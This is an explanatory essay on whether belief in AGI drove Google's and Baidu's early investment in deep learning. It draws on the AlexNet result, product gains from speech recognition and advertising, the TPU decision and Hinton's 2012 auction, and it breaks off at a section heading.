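# Did Corporate Investment in Deep Learning Depend on Belief in AGI?

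## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Deep learning is a form of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Google, Baidu, Facebook, Microsoft and Nvidia began investing heavily in it after 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. One explanation is that it improved products that already made money. Another is that each firm feared what its rivals would do with it. Some of the people in charge may also have believed in artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and thought it was worth funding immediately.

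Whether belief in AGI drove investment also matters because some of the best-known public statements about AGI in those years were warnings that it could end in catastrophe. If those warnings spread belief in AGI, and that belief led companies to invest in deep learning, then the people who gave the warnings may have hastened what they feared.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights and passes on the result. To train the network, engineers run an example with a known answer through it, measure the error, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over millions of examples instead of writing rules for what an object, such as a leopard, looks like.

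Most specialists in computer vision thought little of the method for a long time, until a contest changed their minds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest. Entrants trained their programs on a public set of labelled photographs, then used them to label new photographs whose correct labels the organisers withheld. The 2012 edition had 1,000 categories and about 1.4 million images, while the older contest it was modelled on had 20 categories and about 22,000 images. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

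According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the best error rate fell only from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights trained on graphics chips. Its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that AlexNet was the only deep learning entry that year, that there had been none in the previous two years, and that nearly every entry used deep learning by 2014. The winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained person on the same task.

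Companies had plain reasons to notice deep learning. Microsoft, Google and others already used applied machine learning, which is built to improve an existing product such as search or advertising, so they could use a better method as soon as it appeared. The Conversation's *AI ‘cheating’ scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* attributes the advances to more data, more computing power and more experience, not to a better understanding of intelligence. This suited large internet companies, which had the data and could buy the computers. They were short of people who knew how to use them, and within a few years Hinton was at Google, which had bought his small company at auction, Yann LeCun was at Facebook and Andrew Ng was at Baidu.

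None of this required anyone to believe in AGI. But AlexNet could also strengthen that belief, since a manager might see the same 16.4% error rate as evidence that photo search could improve or as the first sign of a general learning machine. Expected revenue and belief in AGI could therefore both have risen after 2012 for the same reason, so we can't use the timing of the investment to separate their effects.

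### Three claims that people run together

"Did belief in AGI cause the investment?" mixes at least three claims:

1. The returns claim: product returns were enough to justify the investment.
2. The belief claim: AGI belief, a decision-maker's conviction that AGI is achievable and worth paying for now, added to the investment or redirected it.
3. The warnings claim: risk warnings, meaning public arguments that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, produced that belief.

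The returns claim and the belief claim can both be true of one company. Suppose a search firm earns $10 billion a year from advertising. Its engineers expect deep learning to raise that by 2%, or $200 million a year, and the firm funds the project at a cost of $100 million a year. Its founder, who expects to live to see AGI, then adds $30 million a year for a group that trains programs to play video games and has no product in view. The expected return covers the whole $130 million, so the returns claim holds. The firm would not have spent $30 million of that without the founder's conviction, so the belief claim holds too. Someone could therefore find a true memo to quote as proof that the firm invested for profit or that it invested for AGI.

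In the returns claim, "enough" refers to the return managers expected when they approved the investment, since they could not yet know the actual profits. Firms often pass over investments that expected returns would justify, because the budget has gone elsewhere or nobody senior will champion them. If the champion was a believer in AGI, the investment may have depended on that person even though the expected returns were enough to justify it.

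Evidence that belief in AGI led companies to invest is not enough to show that warnings about AGI did. People can come to believe in AGI without reading a warning, for instance from optimistic forecasts, science fiction or AlexNet's win.

Belief in AGI is also distinct from an AGI narrative, which is public or internal talk that presents AI work as a path to AGI, whether or not the speaker believes it. A research director who thinks AGI is centuries off may still talk about it to recruits who find it exciting. The talk then affects hiring because of what the recruits believe, rather than what the director believes.

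### Dependence, and two ways to misread it

An investment depends counterfactually on a cause if, without that cause, the investment would have been smaller, come later or not happened at all. The idea comes from philosophy. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the basic form as "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". English courts use much the same "but for" test in negligence cases. For example, a bakery's purchase of a second oven depends counterfactually on a hotel's contract for bread if the bakery would not have bought the oven without the contract.

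The hard part is describing the world without the cause. David Lewis's 1973 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, does this by comparing how similar possible worlds are to one another. Roughly, one changes the cause and leaves as much else as possible alone. To test whether Google's investment depended on AGI belief, one imagines Google's leaders without the belief but with the same advertising business, rivals and ImageNet results. A broader test removes the belief from everybody, including the researchers who kept working on neural networks when they were out of fashion. That might also remove AlexNet, so the two tests could give different answers.

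An outcome is overdetermined when it has two causes and either would have been enough, so removing one changes nothing. Suppose a haulage firm replaces its old lorries because the new ones save more in fuel than they cost, and in the same year a city bans the old ones from its streets. The firm would have bought the new lorries for either reason alone. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases, but Hitchcock (2007) notes that many treat them as proof that something can be a cause even when the effect does not depend on it. In the same way, a founder's sincere belief in AGI may have been a real reason for investing in deep learning, even though the company might have invested the same amount without it.

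Indirect dependence leads to the opposite mistake, which is to overlook a dependence that exists. A supermarket chain that sees no future in home delivery might start a service anyway because a competitor whose owner is convinced of it has begun to take customers. The chain's files would contain no enthusiasm for delivery, only worry about the competitor, but its spending would still depend on the owner's conviction. Similarly, a firm that doesn't believe in AGI can invest because a rival or supplier that does has already acted. Fear of rivals is therefore only part of the explanation, which must also cover why the rivals acted.

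### Amount, date and direction

A cause can change how much a firm spends, when it starts, or what it spends the money on, and an answer about one of these does not carry over to the others. Suppose a firm would have spent $50 million a year on deep learning from 2015, but a believer in AGI on its board gets it to start in 2013. By the end of 2020 it has spent $400 million instead of $300 million. The total is a third higher only because the firm started earlier, since its yearly spending from 2015 on is the same. The believer has brought the research forward by two years, or by less if other firms would have done the same research in the meantime.

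Direction is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a change in it may not show in total spending. A firm can keep its budget fixed but move half of it from ranking advertisements to training agents that play games, and so build a different kind of system. Research can also grow more slowly than spending. When only a handful of people know how to do the work, a new bidder partly raises their pay and partly moves them from one employer to another.

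### Why a story could move money at all

Talk about AGI could change corporate budgets even though nobody has built it. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, argues that popular stories spread from person to person much as diseases do and change what people spend and invest. Drawing on psychology, he suggests that one way this happens is that people who are unsure how to act fall back on stories they know and take up a role in them. Companies can't calculate the return on AGI in the usual way, because nobody can forecast the revenue from it. The sociology of expectations, the subject of a journal editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, starts from the same kind of uncertainty. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, use the case of transplanting animal organs into people to argue that promises matter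 most before a technology reaches the market, when its value is unproven and somebody has to keep the investment coming.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies this thinking to AGI. The paper argues that AGI promises can attract money for much longer than ordinary hype, which runs out when the product disappoints, because they concern a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check them now. The argument is plausible for start-ups that depend on venture capital, which are the firms the paper applies it to. It fits Google or Facebook less well, since they could pay for research out of profits and didn't need to sell the story to outside investors. The paper also dates AGI's entry into mainstream corporate and investor talk to 2018. If that is right, a general AGI narrative can hardly explain what the big firms did in 2013, although a few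 executives' private belief in AGI still could.

The theory has a more basic weakness. Shiller concedes that no controlled experiment shows that changes in narrative cause economic fluctuations, and that the influence may run from the economy to the stories. In this case, deep learning may have made money first, which made executives optimistic, and they then expressed that optimism by talking about AGI. The theory shows that a narrative could have influenced investment, but finding out whether it did requires records of particular decisions, especially records written before the company invested.

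### Which evidence deserves most trust

For a question about motives, the available kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, the strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Its bias |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents of the time | What decision-makers expected before they knew the outcome | Staff write them to win budgets; in a lawsuit, a party picks which ones the public sees |
| Spending and workload data (what a firm's computers actually ran) | Amount, date and direction | They contain no reasons; firms choose what to disclose, and accounts mix research with routine computing |
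| Sworn testimony | A decision-maker's own account, with a penalty for lying | The witness speaks years later, after preparation with lawyers, and often has a stake in the case |
| Later interviews | Details that nobody wrote down | Memory favours foresight |
| Press releases | The date of a move and the image the firm wanted | Firms write them for investors, customers and recruits |

If the question were only how much companies spent, the order would change and spending data would come first. Even the sources in the top row need caution, because litigants select documents that help their case. A litigant who wants to prove that a company feared a rival will produce the anxious email and leave out the revenue forecast. Microsoft's internal emails about OpenAI, which became public through a court case, are valuable, but if such papers include no product forecast, that does not show that the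 company never made one.

Founders tend to remember their early expectations as closer to what later happened than they were. Brown and Michael describe a common tendency to redefine earlier expectations to fit the outcome, and to credit the technology while forgetting the accidents on which it once depended. An executive who backed deep learning in 2013 to sort photographs could easily remember, after ChatGPT, having foreseen AGI. Founders' statements from the time are biased in a different way, because founders were trying to win support. *Entrepreneurial Storytelling, Future Expectations, and the Paradox of Legitimacy* treats stories about a venture's future as a way to gain legitimacy and backing. Statements that risked the speaker's reputation deserve more weight, such as talk of AGI to colleagues who thought the subject disreputable.

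A budget proposal from before the investment would be convincing evidence for the returns claim if it forecast product gains greater than the cost. For the belief claim, the evidence would be a project that management approved, citing AGI, even though its forecast return was lower than the firm normally required. The warnings claim requires more evidence, showing that a decision-maker was indifferent to AGI, read or heard a warning, and then paid for work on AGI. Few decisions are documented this fully. Where such records are missing, the next best method is to compare firms whose leaders believed in AGI with firms whose leaders did not. This comparison is flawed because the firms were watching one another, so a company whose leaders did not believe in AGI may have spent just as much because a company whose leaders did had invested first.

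## What did Google's products gain from deep learning?

Google's deep learning programme began in 2011 as a side project. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who consulted for Google, had helped set up an experiment with neural networks called Project Marvin. Lewis-Kraus (2016) recounts in *The Great A.I. Awakening* how Ng ran into Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, in an office kitchen and described the work. Dean gave it his "20 percent", the part of the week that Google expected employees to spend outside their main job. Ng and Dean brought in Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience, and then one of Ng's students as an intern. Engineers started calling the project Google Brain. X, Google's laboratory for long-shot ideas, paid for it.

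A few people's part-time work costs a company of Google's size very little, so Google could start without a revenue forecast or a belief in AGI. Later decisions cost more, and most were about particular products.

### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser cuts sound into short slices and estimates which speech sound each slice contains. For 30 years the industry did this with a statistical method called the Gaussian mixture model. *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) dates Google's switch to deep neural networks to 2012. In August of that year, Vanhoucke announced in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (2012) that people speaking to a phone with the latest version of Android were probably talking to a neural network, and that the research behind it had cut the error rate by over 20%. ETCentric's *Google Improves Voice Recognition with Neural Algorithms* (2013) put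 the fall at about 25%. These are relative falls, so a system that had misheard 20 words in every 100 would now mishear 15 or 16. In January 2017 Google confirmed to VentureBeat (2017) that its word error rate had fallen by more than 30% since 2012.

Google released the new recogniser a few months before AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, so it can't have been a reaction to that result. Vanhoucke, who helped lead the effort, told reporters that the size of the improvement "kind of came as a surprise". The 25% gain can't have justified the first experiments, because nobody knew about it yet, though it could justify everything Google spent on speech from 2013 on.

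Speech recognition earned Google nothing directly, but it made searching on a phone easier, and Google sold advertisements beside the search results. An error rate is not enough to work out how many extra searches it brought in or what they were worth.

### Search, translation, photos and advertising

Search was the Google product with the most money behind it. Every day, 15% of the queries Google receives are new to its systems, and its older ranking signals came from engineers' insights about documents and did not learn. Claims Journal's *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (2015) describes RankBrain, a system that turns words and phrases into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the search engine can guess what an unfamiliar phrase means from familiar phrases with similar vectors.

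About five engineers started work on RankBrain. The team grew to dozens after Amit Singhal, who ran search, approved RankBrain for all of Google search in early 2015. Within months, RankBrain was the third most important of the hundreds of signals that determine the order of results. Dean later said it was "involved in every query", according to an article by the journalist Steven Levy that Search Engine Roundtable quotes.

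Google gave two measures of the gain, both weaker than they sound. In the first, search engineers looked at some pages and guessed which ones Google's search technology would rank on top. They were right 70% of the time, and RankBrain 80%. But this measures how well RankBrain predicted Google's own ranking, not whether users preferred the new results. The second measure does concern users. Corrado said that in experiments, switching RankBrain off did as much damage as leaving half of Wikipedia's pages out of the results. He gave no figure, though, and he co-founded Google Brain.

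Even a tiny increase in search revenue would have been enough to justify RankBrain. *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was ‘nowhere near’ the ultimate search* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) gives Google's yearly revenue from search advertising as $80 million in 2000 and just under $200 billion in 2024. If we assume revenue of $50 billion for a year in between, and a team of 50 engineers costing $500,000 each, including their computers, Google would recover the $25 million if better results raised search revenue by 0.05%. A manager could therefore approve RankBrain while doubting most of what its designers said about it.

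Google Translate improved more, but its link to revenue was weaker. It had more than 500 million monthly users in 2016, but its quality had improved only slowly for four years. That November, Google moved much of Translate's traffic to a neural network built in nine months by a team that grew to more than a hundred people. Lewis-Kraus reports that translations improved overnight about as much as they had in the old system's ten years. Translate was free, and Google also built it into Gmail and Chrome, so any return came mostly from people using those products more.

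The evidence for Google Photos is an anecdote. In an article that the Lowy Institute quotes, John Giannandrea, a senior Google executive, chose the service's search function as his example of what machine learning could do. The example is impressive, but it does not measure how much the product gained, and Google Photos was another free service.

Figures for advertising and video would be the most useful, because better ranking there increases revenue almost directly. Google already had an automated system for choosing advertisements before Google Brain existed. O'Reilly quotes a New York Times writer who said that the system weighed millions of variables about users and advertisers, and that Google considered it one of the most sophisticated AI systems ever built. Deep learning therefore replaced or supplemented methods that already worked, and its contribution is only the improvement over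 those methods. Claims Journal lists video among the areas where Google had invested heavily in AI by 2015, but does not report any resulting gain.

Astro Teller, who ran X, said that Google Brain was producing value for Google comparable to the total costs of X, as 9to5Google reported. X's other projects included driverless cars and the Google Glass headset, and Business Insider, citing the Boston Globe, put the laboratory's spending in the billions. If Teller was right, Google Brain had repaid its own costs many times over. But he had a laboratory to defend, and he was describing value rather than revenue. A company can assign almost any value to a better search result. The claim is easier to believe because other parts of Google, where product managers had their own targets to meet, kept adopting the technology. By October 2015, more than 100 teams at Google were working with machine learning,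 according to Fortune (2015).

### Why Google built its own chip

The clearest evidence about Google's motives is a piece of hardware. Google pays to train a network each time it builds a model, but it pays for inference, which means running the finished network for users, every time somebody speaks to a phone. Inference therefore becomes expensive when a feature becomes popular.

From 2006, Google considered special chips for its data centres but decided against them. Few applications could use such chips, and those few could run on computers that would otherwise stand idle. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) write in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that "it's hard to improve on free". Google changed its mind in 2013, when it projected that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised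 the speech. In Dean's version, which Gartenberg (2024) quotes in *TPU transformation*, the users are "hundreds of millions of people". Google's slides for a chip conference, also titled *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, give a higher estimate, that Google would need two to three times its whole fleet if it used only ordinary processors. The slides call this a "success-disaster", a feature so popular that the company can't afford to run it.

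Jouppi and colleagues give the result of the projection without its inputs, but it is possible to see how one could arrive at it. The inputs below are illustrative:

1. Three minutes is 180 seconds out of the 86,400 in a day, or one part in 480. If 480 million people each talk for three minutes, an average of one million are talking at any moment.
2. People talk more at some hours than at others. If the busiest hour has twice the average, Google needs enough computers for two million voices at once.
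3. A speech network runs about 100 times for each second of sound, and every run uses all its weights. The networks that Jouppi and colleagues studied had between 5 million and 100 million weights. With 100 million weights of four bytes each, a run reads 400 megabytes from memory, so one voice requires 40 gigabytes per second.
4. The ordinary server in their comparison had two processors, each able to read 51 gigabytes per second. It could therefore serve about two and a half voices.
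5. Two million voices divided by two and a half comes to 800,000 servers.

A profile of Google's co-founder, the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, puts the company's later fleet at well over a million servers, so 800,000 more would come close to doubling it. The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. A network of 20 million weights would need only about 160,000 servers for the same users. A server can also process several people's speech together and read the weights once for all of them, which saves memory traffic but makes each person wait longer. The original calculation, which Dean called "back-of-the-napkin math", was rough but good enough to show that the cost could be enormous.

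Graphics chips were the obvious alternative, and Google bought them for training, but they suited inference less well. Users expect an answer at once, and under that time limit the Nvidia K80, a graphics chip of the period, was only a little faster than an ordinary processor. Inference also tolerates less precise arithmetic than training. It usually works with 8-bit whole numbers, and Jouppi and colleagues report that multiplying two of these can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers.

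Google designed a chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), that did little except multiply small whole numbers and add up the results. Google wanted ten times the performance of graphics chips for the same cost. To reduce the risk of delay, the engineers put the TPU on a card that plugged into existing servers, and they had it running in data centres 15 months after they started. On Google's workloads, it was on average about 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and graphics chips of its day.

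The Register's *Revealed* (2017) estimated that doubling Google's data centres might have cost $15 billion, since Google had 15 major sites and a large data centre cost about $1 billion. Google probably would not have built 15 data centres so that people could dictate searches. It would more likely have used smaller networks or kept the feature from some users, so the $15 billion should not be counted as money the TPU saved. The chip's benefit was that Google avoided making its products worse through those restrictions. Demand within Google suggests that this benefit was large. Andy Swing, one of the hardware engineers, told Gartenberg that the team had expected to build under 10,000 of the chips and built over 100,000, for uses including advertising, search and speech.

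Jouppi and colleagues wrote their account four years after the projection and had time to tidy up the reasons, but the chip's design is harder to revise in hindsight. A company that cared mainly about reaching AGI would want to train larger networks. Google built the first TPU to serve customers, and designed it around whole-number arithmetic when virtually all training needed decimals. By late 2014, according to Jouppi, training had become the limit on producing new models, and Google made the second TPU able to train. That change also fits the returns claim, because better products needed better models, but it gave Google equipment that any later attempt at AGI could use.

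### Page's perfect search engine

In October 2000, two years after founding Google with Sergey Brin, Page had already described a much larger aim. He told the Academy of Achievement that "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google", meaning a search engine that understood everything on the web and exactly what each user wanted. He said Google was "nowhere near" that but could get incrementally closer, and that this was basically what it worked on. According to O'Reilly, Page said at Stanford in May 2002 that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete".

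This talk sounds sincere, and there was little to gain by it at the time, but it is hard to find a budget that it changed. Google's annual revenue was well over $10 billion by the end of 2006, yet Google Brain did not start until 2011, more than a decade after the interview. A defender of the belief claim can fairly answer that neural networks worked badly for most of that decade, so a believer had little to fund, and that Page returned as chief executive also in 2011. But in Lewis-Kraus's account, Ng and Dean initiated the project, and it needed so little money that its funding did not depend on the chief executive's belief in AGI.

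If Page's outlook did affect funding, it most likely did so through X. Teller said that Google gave X's projects longer than usual to show that they could become profitable. Someone at the top had to tolerate that, and Google Brain benefited from it in its first year or so. But internet balloons and power-generating kites benefited from the same tolerance, so it looks more like a general willingness to fund long shots than a particular belief in AGI.

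Page defended Google's spread of projects on the grounds of usefulness. Lorenzetti (2014), in *Google's Larry Page*, reports him saying that people still got too little knowledge out of computers for the time they spent, and that Google's job was to solve that. By 2016 his successor at Google, Sundar Pichai, was distinguishing current applications from the ultimate goal of AGI, and Lewis-Kraus writes that Pichai believed the company's future depended on "something like this". That is better evidence that Google's leaders believed in AGI than anything Page said in 2000, but it comes too late to explain the speech recogniser, RankBrain or the TPU. Lewis-Kraus's example is also a modest one, a version of Google Maps that can plan a trip to the airport with a stop to buy a nephew a present.

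A more basic difficulty in testing Page's influence is that, if the perfect search engine is an AI, every improvement to search is also a step towards AI. A founder who believes this will approve the same search projects as one who only wants more advertising revenue. They would disagree about a project that promised general ability but no product.

### Would the products have paid for it?

From 2013 on, Google's investment in deep learning almost certainly made commercial sense. By then Google knew that neural networks had cut speech recognition errors by about a quarter. Its search revenue was so large that a gain too small for any user to notice would pay for a large team, and product managers kept asking for more chips than the engineers had planned to build. Belief in AGI isn't needed to explain why Google Brain's work moved into products. The evidence doesn't include a forecast from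 the time that compares expected revenue with cost, so the case rests on arithmetic and on what the company built. That is strong evidence that the investment made commercial sense, but weaker evidence that this was everyone's reason for it.

The role of belief in AGI is less clear in 2011 and 2012. Ng had wanted since 2006 to use deep learning to solve the problem of artificial intelligence, and Lewis-Kraus describes Google Brain as founded on the idea that neural networks might develop "something like human flexibility". Without people who believed that, the project might have started later, though probably not much later. Vanhoucke noted in 2012 that evidence from speech research had recently begun to show that neural networks, an old method, could work at modern scale. A speech team that read this research had its own reason to try them. The delay might have been a year or two, but that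 is a guess.

Google's motives for hiring deep learning researchers are harder to determine. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, recalled the company's offer to Geoffrey Hinton in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014): "Would you like to run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's?" Google could have made that offer because it expected larger networks to lead to AGI, or because larger networks had made fewer mistakes in speech recognition and it wanted the best person to build them. The remark shows what Norvig thought would attract Hinton, but reveals little about what Google hoped to gain. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning who had stayed at his university, favored the commercial explanation. He said that industry wanted to apply the technology to its own tasks, and that those efforts were "on the way towards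 AI, but still far from it".

Product returns also fail to explain how much freedom Google gave its researchers. According to Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?*, Google for some time tied their promotion to recognition from outside the company, a policy that is hard to explain by a wish to sell more advertising. The essay's explanation is that managers did not understand the new field well enough to say which research would be useful, so they left the choice to the researchers. Competition for staff would have had a similar effect, since Bengio counted only about 50 deep learning experts in the world in early 2014, and academics care about publishing. Spending that no product justified could therefore have come from ignorance or a shortage of experts, as well as from belief in AGI. Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for more than $400 million and before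 DeepMind had released a product, is a better case in which to look for that belief.

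## Why did Baidu invest in deep learning so early?

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, was the first company to offer Geoffrey Hinton money for his team. Like Google, it earned its revenue by selling advertisements beside search results, but it was based in Beijing, far from the English-language debate about the dangers of AGI. If Baidu invested early anyway, companies probably didn't need that debate to make them invest.

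Kai Yu brought deep learning to Baidu. According to his web page, Yu led a department at NEC Labs in California until April 2012, working on image recognition and multimedia search, and then ran Baidu's multimedia department. In *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL*, Yang and Yu date the start of Baidu's successful work on deep learning to July 2012, a few months before AlexNet's win.

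The abstract of a 2013 talk, *Large-scale deep learning at Baidu*, gives an engineering reason for the change. A conventional program for sorting photographs uses features, measurements that people choose, such as colours or edges. After 30 years of progress, the sorting step was good and the features had become the bottleneck. A deep network instead learns its own features from raw data.

### The auction of DNNresearch

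Days after Hinton and his students published their AlexNet paper, Yu urged Baidu's leaders to recruit Hinton as quickly as possible. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, recounts what followed. Yu put Hinton in touch with a Baidu vice president, who offered $12 million to hire Hinton and two students for a few years. Baidu's American rivals were calling too, so Hinton asked Baidu if he could collect other offers first, and Baidu agreed. He then set up DNNresearch, a company with no products and no plans to make any, because big technology firms would pay far more for a company than for three new employees.

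Baidu bid against Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up whose co-founder wanted to build AGI. Hinton ran the auction in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, during a research conference. The companies bid by email, and he didn't tell them who they were bidding against. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million.

DeepMind offered shares instead of cash and soon gave up. Microsoft dropped out as the price neared $20 million, came back, and left for good at about $22 million. Yu handled Baidu's bids until the price reached $24 million, when an executive in Beijing took over. Hinton later cut the interval between bids to 30 minutes. Close to midnight, with the price at $44 million, he suspended the auction to sleep. The next day, having chosen Google, he told the bidders the auction was over.

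Hinton could have got more than $44 million for his team. The Google team thought he was joking when he stopped the auction, but he cared more about finding the right home for his research than about getting the highest price. Yu had guessed that Hinton would pick an American company, since his bad back ruled out travel to China. Because Hinton stopped the bidding early, $44 million is a lower limit on what the team was worth to the bidders. Only Baidu and Google were left once the bidding reached about $22 million, and neither had a reason to outbid itself. If the last bids rose in steps of $1 million, each company had offered at least $43 million, or more than $14 million for each member of the team.

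### What the bidders thought they were buying

Metz doesn't report how any bidder decided how much to bid. The obvious asset was the skill of three people, and Google's head of engineering assessed the two students, whom he had never met, at a dinner during the conference. The three firms that pushed up the price also had products or prototypes that used deep learning. Google had released its neural speech recogniser that August, and Baidu had released its own in November. Microsoft's slides for a 2014 machine learning conference quote an article crediting its researchers with a system that translated spoken English into Mandarin in real time. DeepMind, the only bidder whose declared aim was AGI, dropped out too early to raise the price much.

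Product returns don't fully explain Baidu's bids, though. Baidu's final offer was about three and a half times its first, for the same three people with the same skills. Some of the increase is ordinary bargaining, because a buyer with no competition starts low. But Yu also believed that watching rivals bid to the limit had convinced his superiors of how important deep learning would be. A rival's willingness to pay $40 million for the researchers would be evidence of this even to an executive who couldn't judge their work.

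Metz's account relies partly on what people remembered years later, and Yu had reason to remember a lost auction as a useful one. Still, Baidu, a search company, made its offer first, and Google paid $44 million partly because Baidu kept bidding. That order of events counts against the view that AGI labs started the race.

### The Institute of Deep Learning

In January 2013, Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, announced the Institute of Deep Learning, with one site in China and another in Cupertino, California. The Register's *Baidu muscles in on Google's turf with Silicon Valley deep learning lab* (2013) reports his hope that it would one day rank with Bell Labs and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Li made himself its president, according to BigDATAwire's *How Baidu Uses Deep Learning to Drive Success on the Web* (2014). Yann LeCun, then at New York University, told Wired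 in *'Chinese Google' Opens Artificial-Intelligence Lab in Silicon Valley* (2013) that a laboratory devoted to deep learning was "a bit of bold move", because the technology still had far to go.

The best evidence for AGI belief at Baidu is Yu's statement in the same article that he had a "really big dream" of using deep learning to simulate "the intelligence of the human brain". Yu persuaded the company to invest in deep learning, so if he would not have taken up neural networks without that dream, Baidu's early start depended on it. But he was in Cupertino to hire the lab's first researcher there, and recruiting encourages large claims. The product he went on to describe was a search engine that would read web pages and find the answer, instead of giving the user a list of links. In The Next Web's *How 'China's Google' Baidu uses deep learning to make your phone smarter* (2014), he said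 the work was meant to give users better results and increase advertising revenue.

### Fewer errors and more clicks

Baidu claimed that its November 2012 voice search made about 30% fewer errors, according to Wired. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) puts the reduction at a quarter, about the same as Google's. It also reports that errors in reading text from photographs fell by almost a third, which made Baidu's translation app better at translating things like restaurant menus.

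The evidence on advertising is better for Baidu than for Google. Advertisers pay when somebody clicks, so a search engine has to predict which advertisements people will click. Suppose one advertiser pays 10 yuan a click for an advertisement with a 3% chance of being clicked, and another pays 20 yuan for one with a 1% chance. The first earns Baidu an average of 0.30 yuan each time it appears, and the second 0.20. If Baidu's model wrongly predicts a 1.5% chance for the first, Baidu shows the second and loses a third of the income it could have expected from that space.

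*Distributed Hierarchical GPU Parameter Server for Massive Scale Deep Learning Ads Systems* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2020) says that Baidu has used deep networks for this prediction since 2013. The older method, logistic regression, adds up a weight for each feature of the user, the query and the advertisement, and converts the total into a probability. In 2015, the engineers compared the two methods on three months of click data. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen advertisement that somebody clicked above a randomly chosen one that nobody clicked. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On web search, which brought in most of the revenue, the deep network scored 0.767 and logistic regression scored 0.746.

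Zhao and colleagues say that losing even 0.1% of AUC would noticeably reduce revenue, and this gain was more than 20 times that. Baidu's engineers later shrank the network until it fitted on one machine, and it still beat logistic regression. But Baidu kept the full network for web search, along with the cluster of computers needed to train it, because the smaller network lost about one percentage point of AUC. That decision supports the claim that small losses of AUC mattered. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much revenue the gain brought in.

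Li didn't say either. In Baidu's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2013, he told investors that deep learning and language processing had raised the share of users who clicked on advertisements. In the next quarter's call, he credited the same technologies with growth in paid clicks and advertising rates. He had an interest in telling investors that research was paying off. In another call, reproduced by The Singju Post, the company credited similar growth to mobile and deep learning together, and the effects of the two can't be separated using these figures.

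The timing of the statements matters more than their precision. Baidu was already using neural networks in its voice search before it bid at Lake Tahoe or announced the institute. Li had told investors about the advertising gains before the company opened its much larger laboratory in May 2014. Only the first few months of Yu's work came before any result, and Baidu had little to pay for then.

### Andrew Ng and the Silicon Valley lab

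On 16 May 2014, Baidu announced that Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain, would become its chief scientist and run three laboratories, two in Beijing and a new one in Sunnyvale, California. Yu, a friend of Ng's, had urged him to come. The press release gives no budget, but MIT Technology Review reports $300 million over five years for the Sunnyvale lab and a development office on the same floor. Another Wired article, *Man Behind the 'Google Brain' Joins Chinese Search Giant Baidu* (2014), describes the same sum as covering the whole international project. Ng planned to hire 70 researchers and engineers by the end of 2015.

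Sixty million dollars a year was about 1.2% of Baidu's 2013 revenue of 31.9 billion yuan, at roughly 6.2 yuan to the dollar. Executives who had just seen what deep learning did for advertising could reasonably expect another gain of that size. Baidu was also spending far more on its mobile business. It had recently paid $1.9 billion, more than six times the lab's five-year budget, for the mobile app distributor 91 Wireless. When Li listed the company's five strategic areas for investors in early 2014, he did not include AI. He presented deep learning as a way to improve search.

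The shift to phones also gave Baidu a reason to want speech and image recognition soon. Its share of desktop searches in China had fallen from 80% to 75% in a year, and users were moving to small screens, where typing is inconvenient. *AI Expert Predicts Half of Web Searches Will Soon be Speech* (Price, 2014) quotes Ng's forecast that half of all queries would be speech or images within five years.

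The lab's best-known early result was Deep Speech, a speech recogniser that converted audio directly to text without the usual step of identifying separate speech sounds. MediaPost's *Voice Search, Deep Learning Advances From Baidu Led By Former Googler* reports that it made fewer errors on standard tests than systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to Speech Technology's *Baidu's Deep Speech Recognition Bests Google, Apple, and Bing*, it did better in noisy places and when the speaker was far from the microphone. People use phones in such places, but VentureBeat's *Baidu researchers beef up the search giant's speech recognition savvy* notes that Baidu was at first announcing a research result, not a new product.

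Some of the lab's work was further from the market. Ng and Adam Coates, who led the lab, wanted software that could learn as a child does, without thousands of labelled examples. A believer in AGI would have been glad to fund this basic research, but such software would also have saved Baidu the cost of labelling data.

### Killer robots and Mars

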